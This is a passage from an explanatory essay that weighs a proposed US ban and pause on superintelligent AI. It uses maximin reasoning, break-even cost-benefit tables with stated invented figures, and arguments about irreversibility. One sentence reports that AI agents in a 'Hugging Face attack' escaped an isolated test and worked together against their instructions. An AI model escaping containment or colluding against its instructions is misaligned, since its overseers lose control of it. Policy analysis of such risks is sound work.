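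### When maximin is defensible

If there are no usable odds, that is not simply a point against the ban, because it is also part of the usual case for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin in his theory of justice, but only as a rule of thumb for situations with three features:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
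- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. Suppose option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that only "realistic" outcomes count, which limits how many outcomes his principle has to consider.

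Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, builds on Gardiner's argument. He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare but does occur, and he warns that using maximin to remove the worst case may impose high costs and risks, eliminate large benefits or even "miracles", and create new dangers whose odds nobody knows.

In one of his examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, although a country can easily afford that loss. In another, a society faces many hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown odds, and many others that would be very bad and may have a 90% chance of happening. A society that follows maximin could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely disasters.

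Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. He still supports strong protective measures, including for AI, when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

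### Does the ban meet the conditions?

The sponsors can make a good case that reliable probabilities are missing, since informed estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor have, in effect, argued the same. An opponent's best answer is that a planner who doesn't know the exact odds may still know a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, and can work with that instead of using maximin. Supporters such as Scholz, who think catastrophe is the most likely outcome, can't appeal to missing probabilities, because they have already estimated one.

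The ban does worst on the requirement that people have little to gain by taking the risk. Its supporters can reply that people would keep existing AI and specialized tools for medicine and science, and would give up only the additional benefits of a machine that nobody may be able to control. But those benefits could include Sunstein's miracles, such as cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year, which few patients would consider a small gain. The bill's broad definition also weakens the supporters' reply, because it might take away some of the useful AI they expect to keep. A narrow ban on AI that builds better AI would come closer to meeting the requirement.

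Extinction is clearly an outcome one can hardly accept, but it is less clear whether it is realistic in Gardiner's sense. In Betz's terms, the Hugging Face attack verified that agents can escape an isolated test and work together against their instructions, but the disempowerment of humanity is a possibility people have stated but not yet verified.

Opponents can also reply that the ban has the same worst case, because if American companies stop, a foreign government or a secret project might build a superintelligence with less care. The sponsors respond that they would seek international agreements. Lifland and colleagues, who also want an international agreement, add that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and might steal the model itself. Racing ahead would therefore not keep others from getting the technology. That is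 a strong argument against racing, but until other countries agree, the ban would bind only people under American law. If both choices could end in extinction, maximin cannot decide between them, just as it could not over Iraq, and a planner has to ask which choice makes extinction less likely.

### A cheap plan and an expensive ban

The break-even formula, p = C / (rL), shows what supporters of a ban would have to believe. All the costs and effects in this example are invented. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $56 quadrillion, which is eight billion lives at $7 million each. A response plan costs $2 billion between now and 2100 and prevents only a thousandth of the expected loss, because it would seldom help against a superintelligence. A ban costs $200 trillion in lost benefits over the same period. The table shows the expected gain after costs for a ban that halves the risk and for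 one that reduces it by only 1% because other countries largely evade it.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 without the precaution | Response plan | Ban that halves the risk | Ban that removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | −$1.9 billion | −$200 trillion | −$200 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$3.6 billion | −$197 trillion | −$200 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | +$54 billion | −$172 trillion | −$199 trillion |
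| 1 in 100 | +$558 billion | +$80 trillion | −$194 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | +$5.6 trillion | +$2,600 trillion | −$144 trillion |

The plan breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 28,000, far below the median estimate of either group in the 2022 tournament. People who disagree strongly about the danger can therefore still agree to support the plan.

The effective ban breaks even at a probability of about 0.7%. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would reject it, and the median AI expert, at 3%, would support it. If the ban cost a tenth as much, both would support it. The largely evaded ban breaks even only at about 36%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make catastrophe more likely, r is negative and the ban is never worth its cost.

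The dispute depends at least as much on whether a ban would work as on how likely extinction is. People often argue about the odds of catastrophe, but they have produced much less evidence on how much a national or international ban would reduce them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. Their concern is justified. If counting future generations made the loss a million times as large, the effective ban would break even at a probability of about one in 140 million. Almost any story about extinction would then justify almost any expense, and the formula would no longer help anyone choose. Scenarios therefore need to pass something like Gardiner's test of realism before the formula is applied to them.

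### A catastrophe nobody can learn from

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima, investigators could work out what had gone wrong and governments could change the rules. If superintelligent AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to do either, so people have to learn what they can before they take the risk of building it. Pausing its development is one way to give them time to do so.

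Suppose, again with invented figures, that a superintelligence would bring benefits worth $200 trillion if it were safe and would otherwise kill everyone. A pause costs $4 trillion. If the danger is real, research during the pause has a 50% chance of exposing it, in which case nobody builds the superintelligence. Suppose also that a permanent ban would work perfectly, so it would bring neither benefits nor losses.

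| Choice | Expected result if the danger is 1 in 1,000 | Expected result if the danger is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | +$144 trillion | −$362 trillion |
| Pause, learn nothing, then build | +$140 trillion | −$366 trillion |
| Pause, with a 50% chance of exposing the danger | +$168 trillion | −$86 trillion |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 |

At the lower risk, a pause in which researchers learn something is the best choice, even though building at once would also be worthwhile on average. At the higher risk, a permanent ban is best. A pause in which researchers learn nothing is always worse than building now, because it only adds a delay.

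Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for a pause more than the case for a permanent ban. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues for keeping options open while the capabilities of advanced AI remain deeply uncertain. Unlike extinction, a ban could be reversed by a later Congress. But if a ban delayed a cure, the resulting deaths would be irreversible too. Irreversibility also doesn't make a far-fetched danger realistic, since the disasters people feared from particle colliders would have been just as irreversible.

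According to the sponsors' summary, the Act's pause would end once the new department had its rules and review process in place. It would make more sense to end it when researchers had shown they could detect and correct dangerous behavior in the most capable models. They would need access to such models to do that, so a pause that also stopped safety research would defeat much of its purpose.

The forecasts matter because a pause is useful only if it comes in time. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, governments could spend years on research and international negotiation before deciding whether to halt development. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, the chance to pause before a superhuman AI researcher exists may be gone by the end of 2027.
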